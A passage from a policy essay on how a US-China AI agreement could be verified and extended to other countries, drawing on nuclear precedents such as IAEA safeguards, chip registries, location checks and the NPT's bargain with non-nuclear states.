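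Even this system has a margin of error that matters. Japan designed its Rokkasho reprocessing plant to separate about eight tonnes of plutonium a year. A 1% measurement error would amount to 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, so inspectors at such plants also rely on cameras and instruments built into the pipework.

Bookkeeping also cannot detect material that a country never declared. After inspectors found Iraq's hidden programme in 1991, governments drew up the Additional Protocol of 1997. Countries that accept it declare more of their activities and let inspectors visit other sites at short notice and wipe surfaces for traces of enriched uranium.

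The United States and China, as nuclear-weapon states, accept IAEA inspections only at sites they choose to offer. American and Soviet arms control, in which each side inspected the other directly, is a better precedent for checks between rivals. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, American inspectors watched the gates of a missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors watched a plant in Utah.

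### A registry of chips

Yonadav Shavit proposed an AI counterpart in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Governments would track AI chips from the factory so nobody could secretly stockpile them. The chips would occasionally save a record of the weights they were working on, and developers would keep enough information to prove these records came from their declared training runs.

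In the same year, Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* compared verifying AI treaties with verifying nuclear ones. It concluded that governments could make the task about as manageable for AI if they prepared early. They would need ways to inspect hardware without exposing secrets, and they should start with an incomplete system they could extend quickly once they had the political will.

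Later proposals mostly add detail to these designs. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of them and finds a lot of overlap. Most include a registry that tracks each chip from production to its data centre. It would work like the IAEA's accounts of nuclear material, with a serial number for each chip and an entry for every sale, move or disposal. Because chips come in whole units, they are easier to count than plutonium in a pipe.

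Compliance would be easier to check because so few companies make advanced chips. Belfield points out that each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have one to three. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could follow every new chip through fabrication, testing, packaging and installation, and that nobody could currently build a secret factory for advanced chips. They consider only whether this is technically possible, but inspections would also need political agreement. China would have to let foreigners watch SMIC's production for Huawei, and Taiwan would have to accept inspectors acting on behalf of a government that claims its territory.

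No registry of AI chips and their owners exists, though parts of one do. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains that American export filings record how many chips a company has shipped to a customer, but not how many the customer still has. Only some approved foreign data centres must keep inventories and report on them twice a year. Nvidia and server makers are not liable for what happens after a resale unless they know that the reseller plans to divert the chips. Many small firms resell chips, so a registry would have to make every owner report each sale.

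A new registry would also have to cover chips that companies have already sold. Using Epoch AI's data, Koopmanschap and Barten report that analysts can trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the company that owns them. They expect that further work could trace many of the rest but would still leave roughly a million untraced. That is about three times the number needed for the frontier training run in the earlier example, although these chips probably belong to many owners. The untraced chips would matter less each year as new, registered chips made up more of the total.

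### Checking a sample

Inspectors could not visit every chip, but they would not need to. Suppose a country has declared a million chips and has secretly sent 1% of them elsewhere. An inspector draws 300 serial numbers at random from the registry and asks to see those chips. Each has a 99% chance of being where it should be, so the chance that all 300 are there is 0.99^300, or about 5%. The inspector therefore has about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. The general formula is:

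chance of detection = 1 − (1 − share missing)^number of checks

| Share missing | Chips missing out of a million | Checks for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,000 | About 30 |
| 1% | 10,000 | About 300 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | About 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 100 | About 30,000 |

The number of checks needed to detect a diversion depends on the share of chips missing and hardly at all on the total stock, so inspectors need far more checks to detect a small diversion than a large one. A thousand chips could complete a training run about the size of DeepSeek-V3's in 90 days. If the two governments treated a thousand chips as their significant quantity, inspectors would need about 3,000 checks in a country with a million chips. They would have to repeat those checks every few months, because with only one inspection a year, a developer could divert the chips, train a model and return them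 before the next visit.

The formula also assumes that every missing chip is suspicious, but chips break and owners send them away for repair. If 1% are normally absent, inspectors who check 300 chips should expect to find about three missing, and they would need larger samples to notice an unusual number. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research institute RAND, warns that inspectors who rely on sampling may struggle to tell small violations from statistical noise.

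Sampling can't detect undeclared chips, because inspectors draw the sample from the registry and those chips aren't in it. It also doesn't show how a chip is used, so a chip with the right serial number in the right rack could still be training a forbidden model.

Inspectors must also confirm that the chips they see are real. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the alleged scheme involved showing inspectors dummy servers with copied labels in place of machines that were already gone. They advise inspectors to check that the equipment works and to verify the identity of everyone who shows them round.

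Whether chip owners are warned of an inspection matters as much as how careful it is. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) criticises a bill before Congress that lists "periodic" audits as one way for exporters to show where their chips are. Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, fears that owners who know the date could prepare. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that a supplier could ask a customer at short notice to send back a few chips chosen at random. They rate this highly effective, though nobody yet uses it to enforce export controls.

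Staffing would be another limit. The Trump administration has asked Congress for $450 million for the Commerce Department's export bureau in the 2027 fiscal year, but Avellar and Grunewald think even that would be too little. They propose that accredited private auditors do much of the work.

### Checking where a chip is

A remote check of a chip's location would let inspectors save their visits for suspicious cases. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a method in which a trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends a message to the chip, which replies with proof of its identity. The server measures how long the reply takes. Because no signal can travel faster than light, that time limits how far away the chip can be. Satellite navigation is unsuitable because its signals do not get through data centre walls and are easy to fake.

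The time a chip takes to reply to a server limits how far away it can be, because no signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond. Kuala Lumpur is about 2,500 km from Shenzhen, so a message from a server in Kuala Lumpur would take at least 17 milliseconds to reach a chip in Shenzhen and return. If the reply comes within 5 milliseconds, the chip must be less than 750 km away and can't be in China. The chip's owner could delay the reply, but that would only make the chip seem farther away.

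A fast reply therefore proves that a chip is near the server, but a slow one proves little, because network traffic also causes delays. The method can't distinguish a chip in Singapore from one in the Malaysian city across the strait, and it doesn't work for a chip in a warehouse or cut off from the internet. It also depends on the chip's proof of identity, which usually relies on a secret key stored in the hardware. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access might extract the key. They propose recognising chips by tiny differences in their hardware. Their technique has identified up to 100% of chips correctly, but only in small tests.

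IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024) identified this delay method as the most promising. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) rates its feasibility as high but estimates that it would take two to four years to set up. Avellar and Grunewald think governments could set it up in about one year.

The chip industry appears divided on whether location checks are practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the Chip Security Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that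 the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to questions about Foster's account.

Nvidia's later actions support Foster's claim. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for American auditors. The tool already covers more than 100,000 chips, but that is under 2% of the number Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship this year, and its use so far does not show that it would defeat a determined smuggler.

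Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that location tracking does not fit how companies build, deploy and move chips. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's CSET, favours delay checks backed by physical inspections, which would produce leads and raise smugglers' costs, but finds "significant shortcomings" that supporters have neglected. Leads would be useful enough for a joint regime, because Beijing and Washington could follow them up together in third countries. The two governments would first have to agree on who ran the landmark servers, and Huawei would have to build the same feature into its chips.

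### Finding undeclared data centres

To find chips missing from the registry, governments would look for the buildings that house them. Koopmanschap and Barten examined how the outward signs of a data centre weaken as it gets smaller. The table combines their findings with the amount of training a data centre of each size allows in 90 days, under the same assumptions as the earlier example.

| Computing power, in H100s | What is visible from outside | Training in 90 days |
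|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Very large cooling and power equipment, difficult to conceal | 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP, about five times GPT-5's estimated total |
| 10,000 | About 10 megawatts of power and unusually large cooling plant for the building | 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP, more than GPT-4 |
| 1,000 | Cooling units like those of a hospital or supermarket | 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP, about the same as DeepSeek-V3 |
| 100 | Nothing distinctive, as everything fits in a 12-metre container | 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, but enough chips to run Kimi K3 |

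Satellites work well for detecting the largest clusters. A data centre with 10,000 H100s needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor, but it gives off so much heat that it usually has cooling towers or large chillers. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. Joshua Clymer's automated system for recognising data centres in satellite images found every one above 10 megawatts in his sample but none below.

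Electricity records have similar limits. Steady power use day and night distinguishes a data centre from an office, but not from a cryptocurrency mine, a telephone exchange or some factories. Inspectors could work through the world's data centres above 10 megawatts one by one, as there are perhaps 335 to 1,325 of them. But there are 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, and millions of ordinary businesses use about as much electricity as the smallest of these.

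Koopmanschap and Barten base their figure of 10,000 chips on Clymer's analysis alone, and intelligence agencies can probably do better with secret sources. But they also assume that nobody is trying to hide chips, and they think a government that tried might conceal between 10,000 and 100,000. More efficient hardware also makes checking harder, since a 10-megawatt building can do more training with each new generation of chips.

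They conclude that the search for hidden data centres would be the first part of a verification system to fail if dangerous models came to need less compute. A working registry would help because governments would need only one thorough search, when the agreement began. After that, sending new chips to a hidden site would leave a gap in the records that someone would notice.

### Checking what chips compute

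Inspectors can count plutonium without knowing its purpose, but they must also check how chips are used, because the same chip can train a dangerous model or forecast the weather. The RAND study divides this work into four tasks: checking that the developer's account of its computing is true, that the computing it describes is allowed, that declared data centres do no undeclared computing, and that no undeclared data centres exist. A cheat will exploit whichever task inspectors do worst, so the system is about as reliable as their work on that task.

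Shavit's method is meant to detect false accounts of training. The developer regularly saves the model's weights during training, along with the data and code used between saves. An inspector picks one interval between saves at random, repeats that part of the training on a trusted computer, and compares the result with the next saved copy, so only a small part of the run needs repeating. Even if the developer's account is true, the results may differ slightly because large clusters do not always add numbers in the same order. Inspectors would have to decide how much difference to accept.

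To find undeclared work, inspectors could estimate how much a data centre could have computed and subtract what the operator declared, much as the IAEA accounts for nuclear material. As at Rokkasho, a small percentage error could hide a significant amount. With a cluster large enough for a 10^27 FLOP training run, an operator could hide 10^25 FLOP within a 1% error, which equals the EU's threshold and is enough for about three training runs the size of DeepSeek-V3's.

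Cloud companies already have some of the data needed for this accounting. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that they record the type of chips, hours of use and power consumption to bill customers. Software has used such data to recognise AI training with 95% accuracy. But operators cooperated in those tests, and nobody has tested the software systematically against people trying to disguise their work.

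RAND's study describes six ways to check compliance, which it calls layers:

- security features inside the chips, which could log what the chips do
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors outside the chips, such as power meters
- programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence agencies

Each method could in principle cover all four tasks, so if one failed, another might still detect the cheating. Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence need no new technology, but how well they work is uncertain because it depends on how many people know about a violation and whether any of them will talk. An engineer in China would take a huge risk by reporting a secret project to a body that included Americans.

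The technical layers offer more precise evidence but are not ready. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined government could evade them until researchers solve a long list of problems. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) draws on many of the same tools, including on-site inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and monitoring devices on and around the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that on-site inspectors could at least shut down a data centre if they were unsure what it was doing, though governments would want to avoid this costly step.

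A meter inside each chip would be the closest equivalent to the IAEA's instruments. H100s already count their operations, but the counters are meant for finding faults, and an owner could tamper with them. A secure version might take up less than 1% of the chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that leading companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop it, and another four years to get it into enough data centres. Deployment might go faster, because new chips quickly come to provide more total computing power than old ones.

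The same paper argues that these devices do not have to be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves a visible trace. An IAEA seal likewise cannot stop someone from opening a container, but it shows inspectors that the container has been opened, and the country then has to explain why.

| Check | State in December 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Site inspections and export records | In use | Too few staff, and forged evidence |
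| Satellite images and power use | Usable for large sites | Small sites look ordinary |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Usable | Success is hard to predict |
| Cloud billing records | Usable | Cover one provider at a time and miss private data centres |
| Location checks | Early use | Depend on secure keys and connected chips |
| Software that recognises training | Works in cooperative tests | Untested against disguise |
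| Identifying chips by their hardware | Small prototype | Unproven on a large scale |
| International chip registry | Proposed | Needs help from every chip-producing country |
| Secure meters and devices that intercept data between chips | Proposed | Years of development, and mutual distrust of suppliers |

Most of these methods suit large-scale computing. RAND's study covers only activity that uses thousands of advanced chips for months. Almost none of the methods would detect someone running a copied model on 64 chips. IAEA-style accounting would not reveal stolen weights either, because copying a file leaves the original in place.

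### Inspection and secrecy

Rivals usually keep arming even though both would save money by agreeing to stop. Coe and Vaynman, whose theory of superpower collusion helps explain the NPT, argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that this is because inspections often can't reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing so much that they endanger the inspected country. They find this problem in the arms races between the world wars and during the Cold War, and in the dispute over Iraq's weapons.

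Inspections can be used for spying. In the 1990s American intelligence used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to listen in on Iraqi officials. An AI inspector could do more harm, because someone with full access to a developer's servers could copy its best model, while someone who measures a stock of plutonium can't carry a bomb away. Records of a data centre's work could also expose customers' private data, the company's training methods, or military and intelligence projects that share the same chips.

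The location of chips is less sensitive than what they are used for. Baker and colleagues observe that a list of data centres could help an enemy choose targets, but that the United States and the Soviet Union gave each other the locations of their nuclear bases despite the same risk. The two governments could therefore start with registries and location checks. A rule on testing models before release conflicts most with secrecy, because it requires access to the models themselves.

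One remedy is to have a machine measure the secret item and show the inspector only the result. From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on instruments that would measure plutonium in a closed container and show a green or red light, without revealing the design of the weapon part inside. The project never led to routine inspections, largely for political reasons.

Confidential computing, a security feature of some recent AI chips, could do something similar for models. The developer would supply an encrypted model and the inspector an encrypted set of tests. Both would first check the program that runs the tests on the model. The chip would release only a short result, such as pass or fail, with a digital signature to show that the agreed program produced it. Washington could then test a Chinese model without seeing the weights or revealing its own knowledge of hacking.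 Britain's AI Security Institute has tried confidential testing with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit. But Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break the existing versions, and governments would have strong reasons to try.

Both sides would also have to trust the chip. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain possible "backdoors" in its H20 after American politicians called for location tracking. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill of that name, responds to similar fears by saying that the bill forbids kill switches. But the passage it quotes says only that nobody may read the bill as requiring one, which would be unlikely to reassure Beijing. To build trust, Baker and colleagues suggest small computer clusters that experts from both countries would examine and guard together.

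Giving auditors wide access to companies is an alternative that needs little new technology. They would interview staff, read internal documents, watch tests and examine models, then report only whether the company had complied. Belfield expects independent testers to need controlled access to models and perhaps to the weights. Human auditors can follow up an odd remark or a missing file, which a fixed test can't do. Companies already let financial auditors see confidential accounts.

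The objections to using auditors are serious, though. Auditors who knew the secrets of several leading laboratories would be attractive targets for spies and for companies looking to hire. If the companies they audited paid them, they would have reason to be lenient. Neither government is likely to trust a firm from the other country, and few people elsewhere have the necessary expertise. Baker and colleagues also think confidentiality is harder to protect with human testers than with automatic tests. Each country could instead use its own auditors and share their conclusions, but each would then be relying on the honesty of the government it wanted to check.

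For now, Washington and Beijing could verify an agreement not to publish dangerous weights, and they would have a good chance of finding very large undeclared data centres. They could also begin to track new chips in third countries. They could not yet prove to each other that every frontier model had passed an honest test, or that a military laboratory was not training one in secret. Baker and colleagues expect that even a mature system could not prevent violations indefinitely as chips and algorithms improve. They think its main use would be to ensure that governments understand the newest AI capabilities, and can use them for defence, before those capabilities spread.

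## What other countries would get in return

Premise 7 is that the United States and China can bring third countries into an agreement. The NPT has about 190 members, and all but five gave up the right to build nuclear weapons when they joined. The treaty promised them something in return, and Washington and Moscow added rewards and threats of their own.

### The exchange in the treaty

The Nonproliferation Treaty mainly exchanges a promise not to acquire nuclear weapons (Article II) for a promise to share civilian nuclear technology "with due consideration for the needs of the developing areas of the world" (Article IV). Article III connects the two by requiring countries that want to buy nuclear material to accept inspectors. Article I also helps countries that give up the bomb, because it forbids the nuclear powers to give nuclear weapons to their neighbours.

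The treaty does not specify how much help members should get, and only about 30 countries run nuclear power stations today. Article V promised cheap access to nuclear explosions for peaceful uses such as digging canals and harbours, but no non-nuclear member ever received one. For most members, their neighbours' restraint was probably worth more than the technology. Argentina and Brazil, which had both developed enrichment in secret, began inspecting each other's plants in the early 1990s, before either had joined the NPT and without needing a payment from a superpower.

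### Protection and pressure

The NPT does not mention alliances, but American protection did more than access to reactors to keep some of the most capable countries from building weapons. West Germany hosted American troops and was covered by NATO's nuclear guarantee. South Korea began a secret weapons programme in the early 1970s, when President Nixon withdrew about 20,000 American troops. It then tried to buy a French reprocessing plant, but cancelled the purchase in 1976 after American officials warned that it would endanger the whole alliance. In 1988 the United States made Taiwan shut down a research reactor after a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist defected with evidence of weapons work.

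The threats worked because these countries had protection to lose. Countries without a nuclear ally got much less. In June 1968 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain told the UN Security Council that they would seek help for any non-nuclear member of the treaty that suffered a nuclear attack, but any permanent member of the Council could veto that help. In 1994 Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders when it agreed to give up the Soviet warheads on its territory, but Russia annexed Crimea in 2014.

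### Haves and have-nots

India has been the most persistent critic of the NPT's two classes of member. China defeated India in a border war in 1962 and tested a bomb in 1964, early enough to qualify as a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty. India sought a security guarantee from the superpowers, got none it considered reliable, and refused to sign. After India's tests of 1998, Jaswant Singh, who soon became foreign minister, called the system "nuclear apartheid".

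India never joined the Nonproliferation Treaty but eventually became able to buy foreign reactors and fuel. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which exporters had formed in response to India's first nuclear test, exempted it from the usual conditions of sale. India opened its civilian reactors to inspectors and kept the others for its weapons programme. Countries that had given up nuclear weapons to get the same access had reason to feel cheated.

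Their other complaint concerns Article VI, the promise to negotiate towards disarmament. The United States and the Soviet Union had about 39,000 nuclear warheads between them in 1968 and more than 60,000 by the mid-1980s. Their arsenals have since shrunk by over 80%, though more because the Cold War ended than because of the treaty. The last agreement that capped American and Russian long-range weapons expired in February 2026. In 2017, 122 countries adopted a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined it.

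Despite this resentment, only North Korea has announced its withdrawal from the treaty. But the resentment has made the system harder to improve. Brazil, for example, has refused the stricter inspections of the Additional Protocol, partly because the nuclear powers have not disarmed. Third countries could likewise sign an unfair AI agreement and then resist every attempt to tighten it.

### An AI bargain, clause by clause

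In an AI version of Article I, Washington and Beijing would promise not to publish dangerous weights or give them to anyone else. They would have to decide whether putting a closed model on servers in an allied country counts as giving it away. Moscow tolerated American bombs in Europe that stayed under American control, which suggests that hosting a model abroad would not count if its weights were encrypted and only the supplier could unlock them.

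In return, third countries would promise not to publish dangerous models. This would be formally fairer than the NPT because the same rule would bind American, Chinese and French companies, though most of the closed models would still belong to American and Chinese ones. Rationing chips would directly reproduce the NPT's division of countries into two classes. Hatz notes that schemes run by a "club" of advanced states risk dividing the world in this way, and describes an alternative by Emery-Xu and colleagues, "NPT+", which would let advanced AI spread to a limited extent, under shared rules on its use and with a system for sharing the benefits.

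The international agency that Belfield proposes would have a duty to share the benefits of AI. Safety institutes in each country would do much of the work that IAEA inspectors do under Article III, testing models before release and reporting the results. In 2024 Belfield listed ten countries, all rich, and the EU as members of a network of such institutes. If only countries with a good institute could get the best terms, most poor countries would start at a disadvantage, so the United States and China would probably have to pay for institutes in those countries.

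The counterpart to Article IV would be access to chips or to hosted models. The nuclear record is a reason to offer hosted models. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) warn that technology and trained staff from Atoms for Peace sometimes ended up in weapons programmes. (They disclose that Anthropic's Claude largely wrote this part of their paper.) India's first bomb supports the warning. Apart from what they can learn by distillation, customers learn less from a hosted model than they did from a reactor, whereas a country that buys enough chips can train any model it likes.

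Access to AI is worth more to most countries than access to reactors, because nearly every business and public service can use it. But they already have this access without signing anything. American companies sell hosted models almost everywhere, and anyone can download Chinese weights. An agreement would therefore start by taking away future open-weight models that fail the tests, so third countries would want better terms than they have now. These could include guaranteed prices, models that work well in their languages, and servers on their own territory.

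Article VI is harder to match, because Mallaby's plan would let both powers keep building stronger models. They could promise to negotiate limits on their own development, but third countries would have reason to doubt a promise with no deadline, since the nuclear powers made one in Article VI and still have their weapons. A more credible offer would be to let restrictions expire. Testers could re-examine each closed model every year, and its developer would be free to publish it once defenders had repaired the flaws it could exploit. This would suit models restricted for their hacking ability, but not a model that could help someone make a pathogen.

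A security guarantee would have to cover the attacks that third countries are likely to suffer. When Anthropic found that Mythos could discover thousands of software flaws, it gave early access to what Dodge and Hochberg call a "privileged class of defenders". The two powers could promise to give banks, hospitals and power companies in third countries similar early access, warn those countries of dangerous incidents, and help them recover from attacks. The alert channel that Trump and Xi approved in September covers only the United States and China. Third countries would also want a promise that neither power would use its control of AI to coerce them, but that promise would be harder to believe.

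### Access that a supplier can cut off

In June 2026 the American licensing order led Anthropic to switch off its two best models for every customer. Mallaby would offer kill switches to countries with responsible safety institutes. He explained on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast that a European petrochemical company that depends on American AI would have good reason to want the switch in Europe, in case someone unreliable in the White House cut off its access on a whim.

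He does not say whether the supplier would keep a switch as well. The table shows why this matters.

| Who can switch the model off | If a customer misuses it | If the supplier's government wants to put pressure on the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier only | Supplier can stop it | It can cut the partner off |
| Supplier or partner | Either can stop it | It can still cut the partner off |
| Partner only | Partner has to notice and act | It can withhold updates and new chips, but the existing model keeps running |
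| Both, acting together | Stopping it is slowest | Partner can refuse |

Adding a second switch, so that either side could shut off access to the model alone, would improve safety but wouldn't make the partner independent, because the supplier could still cut it off. For the partner to be independent, the supplier would have to give up its own switch and keep the model on servers where the partner's staff might steal the weights or overlook misuse. A compromise would be to let either side cut off a customer who was attacking someone, but require both to agree before cutting off a whole country.

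Long notice before a cut-off would also make hosted models more attractive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company gains 10 a year from a hosted model and would gain 7 from a weaker open-weight model on its own machines. If a sudden cut-off would cost it 30 in lost work, the hosted model is the better choice only if the chance of a cut-off is below 10% a year (3 ÷ 30). If long notice reduced that cost to 6, the company could accept a chance of up to 50%. A few weeks of disruption like those in June 2026 can therefore make the offer less attractive for a long time, even if the government soon restores access.

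Nuclear customers have also worried about losing their supply. The United States agreed in 1963 to supply fuel for India's reactors at Tarapur, but after India's nuclear test Congress set new conditions that India would not accept. France took over as supplier in 1982. An agreement between the two main suppliers of AI would make such a replacement less likely, because a country that lost access to American models could no longer count on China to provide others. The loss would also be more sudden, since reactor operators can store fuel for months or years, while a supplier can cut off access to a hosted model within seconds.

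The IAEA has a partial remedy for countries that lose their supply of nuclear fuel for political reasons. Since 2019 it has kept 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium for them in Kazakhstan. An AI agency could similarly keep a fairly recent closed model running in a neutral country. The model would fall behind the newest ones, but a hospital that had lost its supplier could keep working. With such a reserve and a rule on notice, most countries could accept access that someone else controls, but they could not accept it on the terms that Washington offered in June.

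### Who needs whom

Other countries lack a full AI industry, but the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan control steps in chipmaking that neither the United States nor China can easily replace. Mallaby would advise a European leader to build on such strengths, and on the British chip designer Arm, instead of seeking complete independence. A country with such strengths could bargain for the AI models it wants.

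He doubts that this leverage would survive a confrontation. He expects ASML to obey Washington because it wants American customers and does some manufacturing in the United States. He finds part of a scenario called *Europe 2031* plausible. In that scenario, the United States first rations Europe's access to AI and then demands a controlling stake in ASML. But the threat is weaker than the scenario suggests, because American companies need ASML's machines and engineers as much as Europe needs American chips. No supplier is likely to refuse Washington alone, but together they could reasonably ask for a vote on how the regime worked.

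Taiwan would need special treatment, since Beijing will not sign an agreement with Taiwan's government. There is a precedent in the IAEA, which still inspects Taiwan's nuclear plants under an arrangement that involves the United States, even though Taiwan lost its UN seat in 1971.

The Gulf states have money and electricity. The United Arab Emirates plans a five-gigawatt data centre campus in Abu Dhabi, which would have enough power for about seven clusters of 320,000 H100s, assuming the same ratio of power to computing capacity as Huawei's Horinger site. Washington relaxed its chip curbs on the UAE after the country's support in the Iran conflict, according to a July headline in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. If the United States uses chips to reward military help, it has less to offer in return for restraint in AI, and other countries will learn that access to chips doesn't depend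 on safety.

The poorest countries have little to bargain with, but an agreement needs less from them because they are unlikely to train a dangerous model themselves. Washington and Beijing could start with the chip suppliers and with countries whose companies already train strong models, such as France, South Korea and the UAE. Most other governments could join later. The two powers should still not ignore them, because any member could more easily leave a regime that looks like a cartel.

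### Two rival offers

Washington and Beijing are already recruiting partners separately. In December 2025, the State Department launched Pax Silica, a group meant to secure supplies of chips, minerals and energy. *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (Kertai, 2026) counts seven founders and 25 signatories by August 2026. *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (Combs, 2026) lists the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, India, Qatar and the UAE as members. Taiwan also takes part, so the group includes every chip supplier that a joint regime would need.

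In July 2026 China and 28 other countries founded the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Brazil were among them, and Iran, Viet Nam and others signed later that month (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). President Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places for AI training over five years (China Economic Review, *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations*, 2026).

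| | Pax Silica | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 25 signatories by August 2026 | 38 founding members by November 2026 |
| Legal form | Non-binding declaration | Treaty, which China was the first to approve, in November |
| Main offer | Investment, secure supplies and wider access to compute | Training and help in building AI capacity |
| Attitude to rules | Growth before strict regulation | Safe and fair AI, with open-source sharing |

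So far both offers give other countries fairly little. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, finds few tangible results and warns that the effort will suffer if partners see no clear benefit. Membership in Pax Silica does not guarantee access to chips either, since the November chip rule still applies to Singapore, a founding member. WAICO is not yet fully operational, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

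The two groupings compete. Pax Silica's founding declaration promises to protect sensitive technology from "countries of concern" (Lokmat Times, *US forms Pax Silica with allies*), a term Washington applies to China. Dodge and Hochberg see WAICO as a rival to the British and American safety institutes, and think Beijing would set WAICO's rules. They want Washington to pressure its allies and deny technology to China, without any treaty. That might preserve an American lead, but like any plan that leaves China out, it would not cover Chinese open-weight models.

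The competition also pushes each side away from the rules an agreement would need. In June, 35 countries signed a statement on AI at the Pax Silica summit. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises it as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation, which is hard to reconcile with compulsory testing. Meanwhile, China Daily reported that a Chinese official had praised open-source sharing and rejected "closed and exclusive development models". A rule against publishing dangerous weights would require Beijing to tell its partners that some models must stay closed.

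Neither grouping forbids a common rule, however. WAICO's founding agreement includes safety among its aims, and Pax Silica's members can add to their non-binding declaration at any time. Bean points out that Pax Pass, an American project to modernise customs and ports, starting in Panama, could help to track AI chips. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of the NPT. Washington and Beijing could similarly propose the same short clause on testing and release to their own partners, and neither would have to join the other's organisation.

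Kazakhstan, which belongs to both groupings, would then face one rule instead of two. Countries in neither would need another way to join, probably through the UN. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended WAICO's launch and warned that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". Premise 7 is therefore plausible if the two powers first agree with each other and offer access that they cannot withdraw at will. While they compete for partners, a third country can refuse conditions from one and turn to the other, as India did when France replaced the United States as its fuel supplier.

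## Whether an imperfect agreement is better than none

Premise 8 is that an imperfect agreement would be better than none. Any agreement that Washington and Beijing could reach soon would have gaps, because testers would miss some dangerous abilities and brokers would still smuggle small numbers of chips. The nuclear system has always had gaps too, yet only nine countries have the bomb. How encouraging that record is for AI depends on how much the NPT helped keep the number low, and on whether a failure of AI controls would do as little damage as most failures of nuclear controls have.

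### The forecasts and what happened

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 might have them in the 1970s. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes him calling this prospect "the greatest possible danger and hazard". A month earlier his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had given him a secret study naming eight countries that might get the bomb by 1973. McNamara expected many more to follow, since the cost might fall by a factor of two to five.

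Most experts were just as pessimistic. Robichaud writes in Asterisk that the scholar Moeed Yusuf reviewed forecasts from 1949 to 1964 and found that an overwhelming majority of experts considered the spread of the bomb inevitable. They tended to assume that any country able to build a bomb would do so. The table shows what the eight countries on McNamara's list did.

| Country | Joined the NPT | Nuclear weapons |
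|---|---|---|
| China | 1992 | Tested in 1964 |
| Israel | Never | Built in secret by 1967 |
| India | Never | Tested in 1974 |
| South Africa | 1991 | Built six, then dismantled them before joining |
| Sweden | 1970 | None |
| Australia | 1973 | None |
| West Germany | 1975 | None |
| Japan | 1976 | None |

Half of the countries on the list built nuclear weapons, though only China and Israel did so by 1973. Pakistan and North Korea, which were not on the list, built them later. SIPRI (2026), a Swedish institute that tracks the world's arsenals, still counts nine nuclear-armed states.

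The four countries on the list that joined the treaty by 1976 never built a bomb, and the four that stayed out all did. This could mean that the treaty worked, or that countries joined only after deciding they didn't want a bomb. Sweden had largely abandoned its weapons plans before it joined, and West Germany and Japan relied on American protection.

### How much the treaty contributed

Researchers call this the selection problem. Suppose that 90 out of 100 countries did not want a bomb and joined the treaty, while the ten that wanted one stayed out. No member would build a bomb, even if the treaty had no effect.

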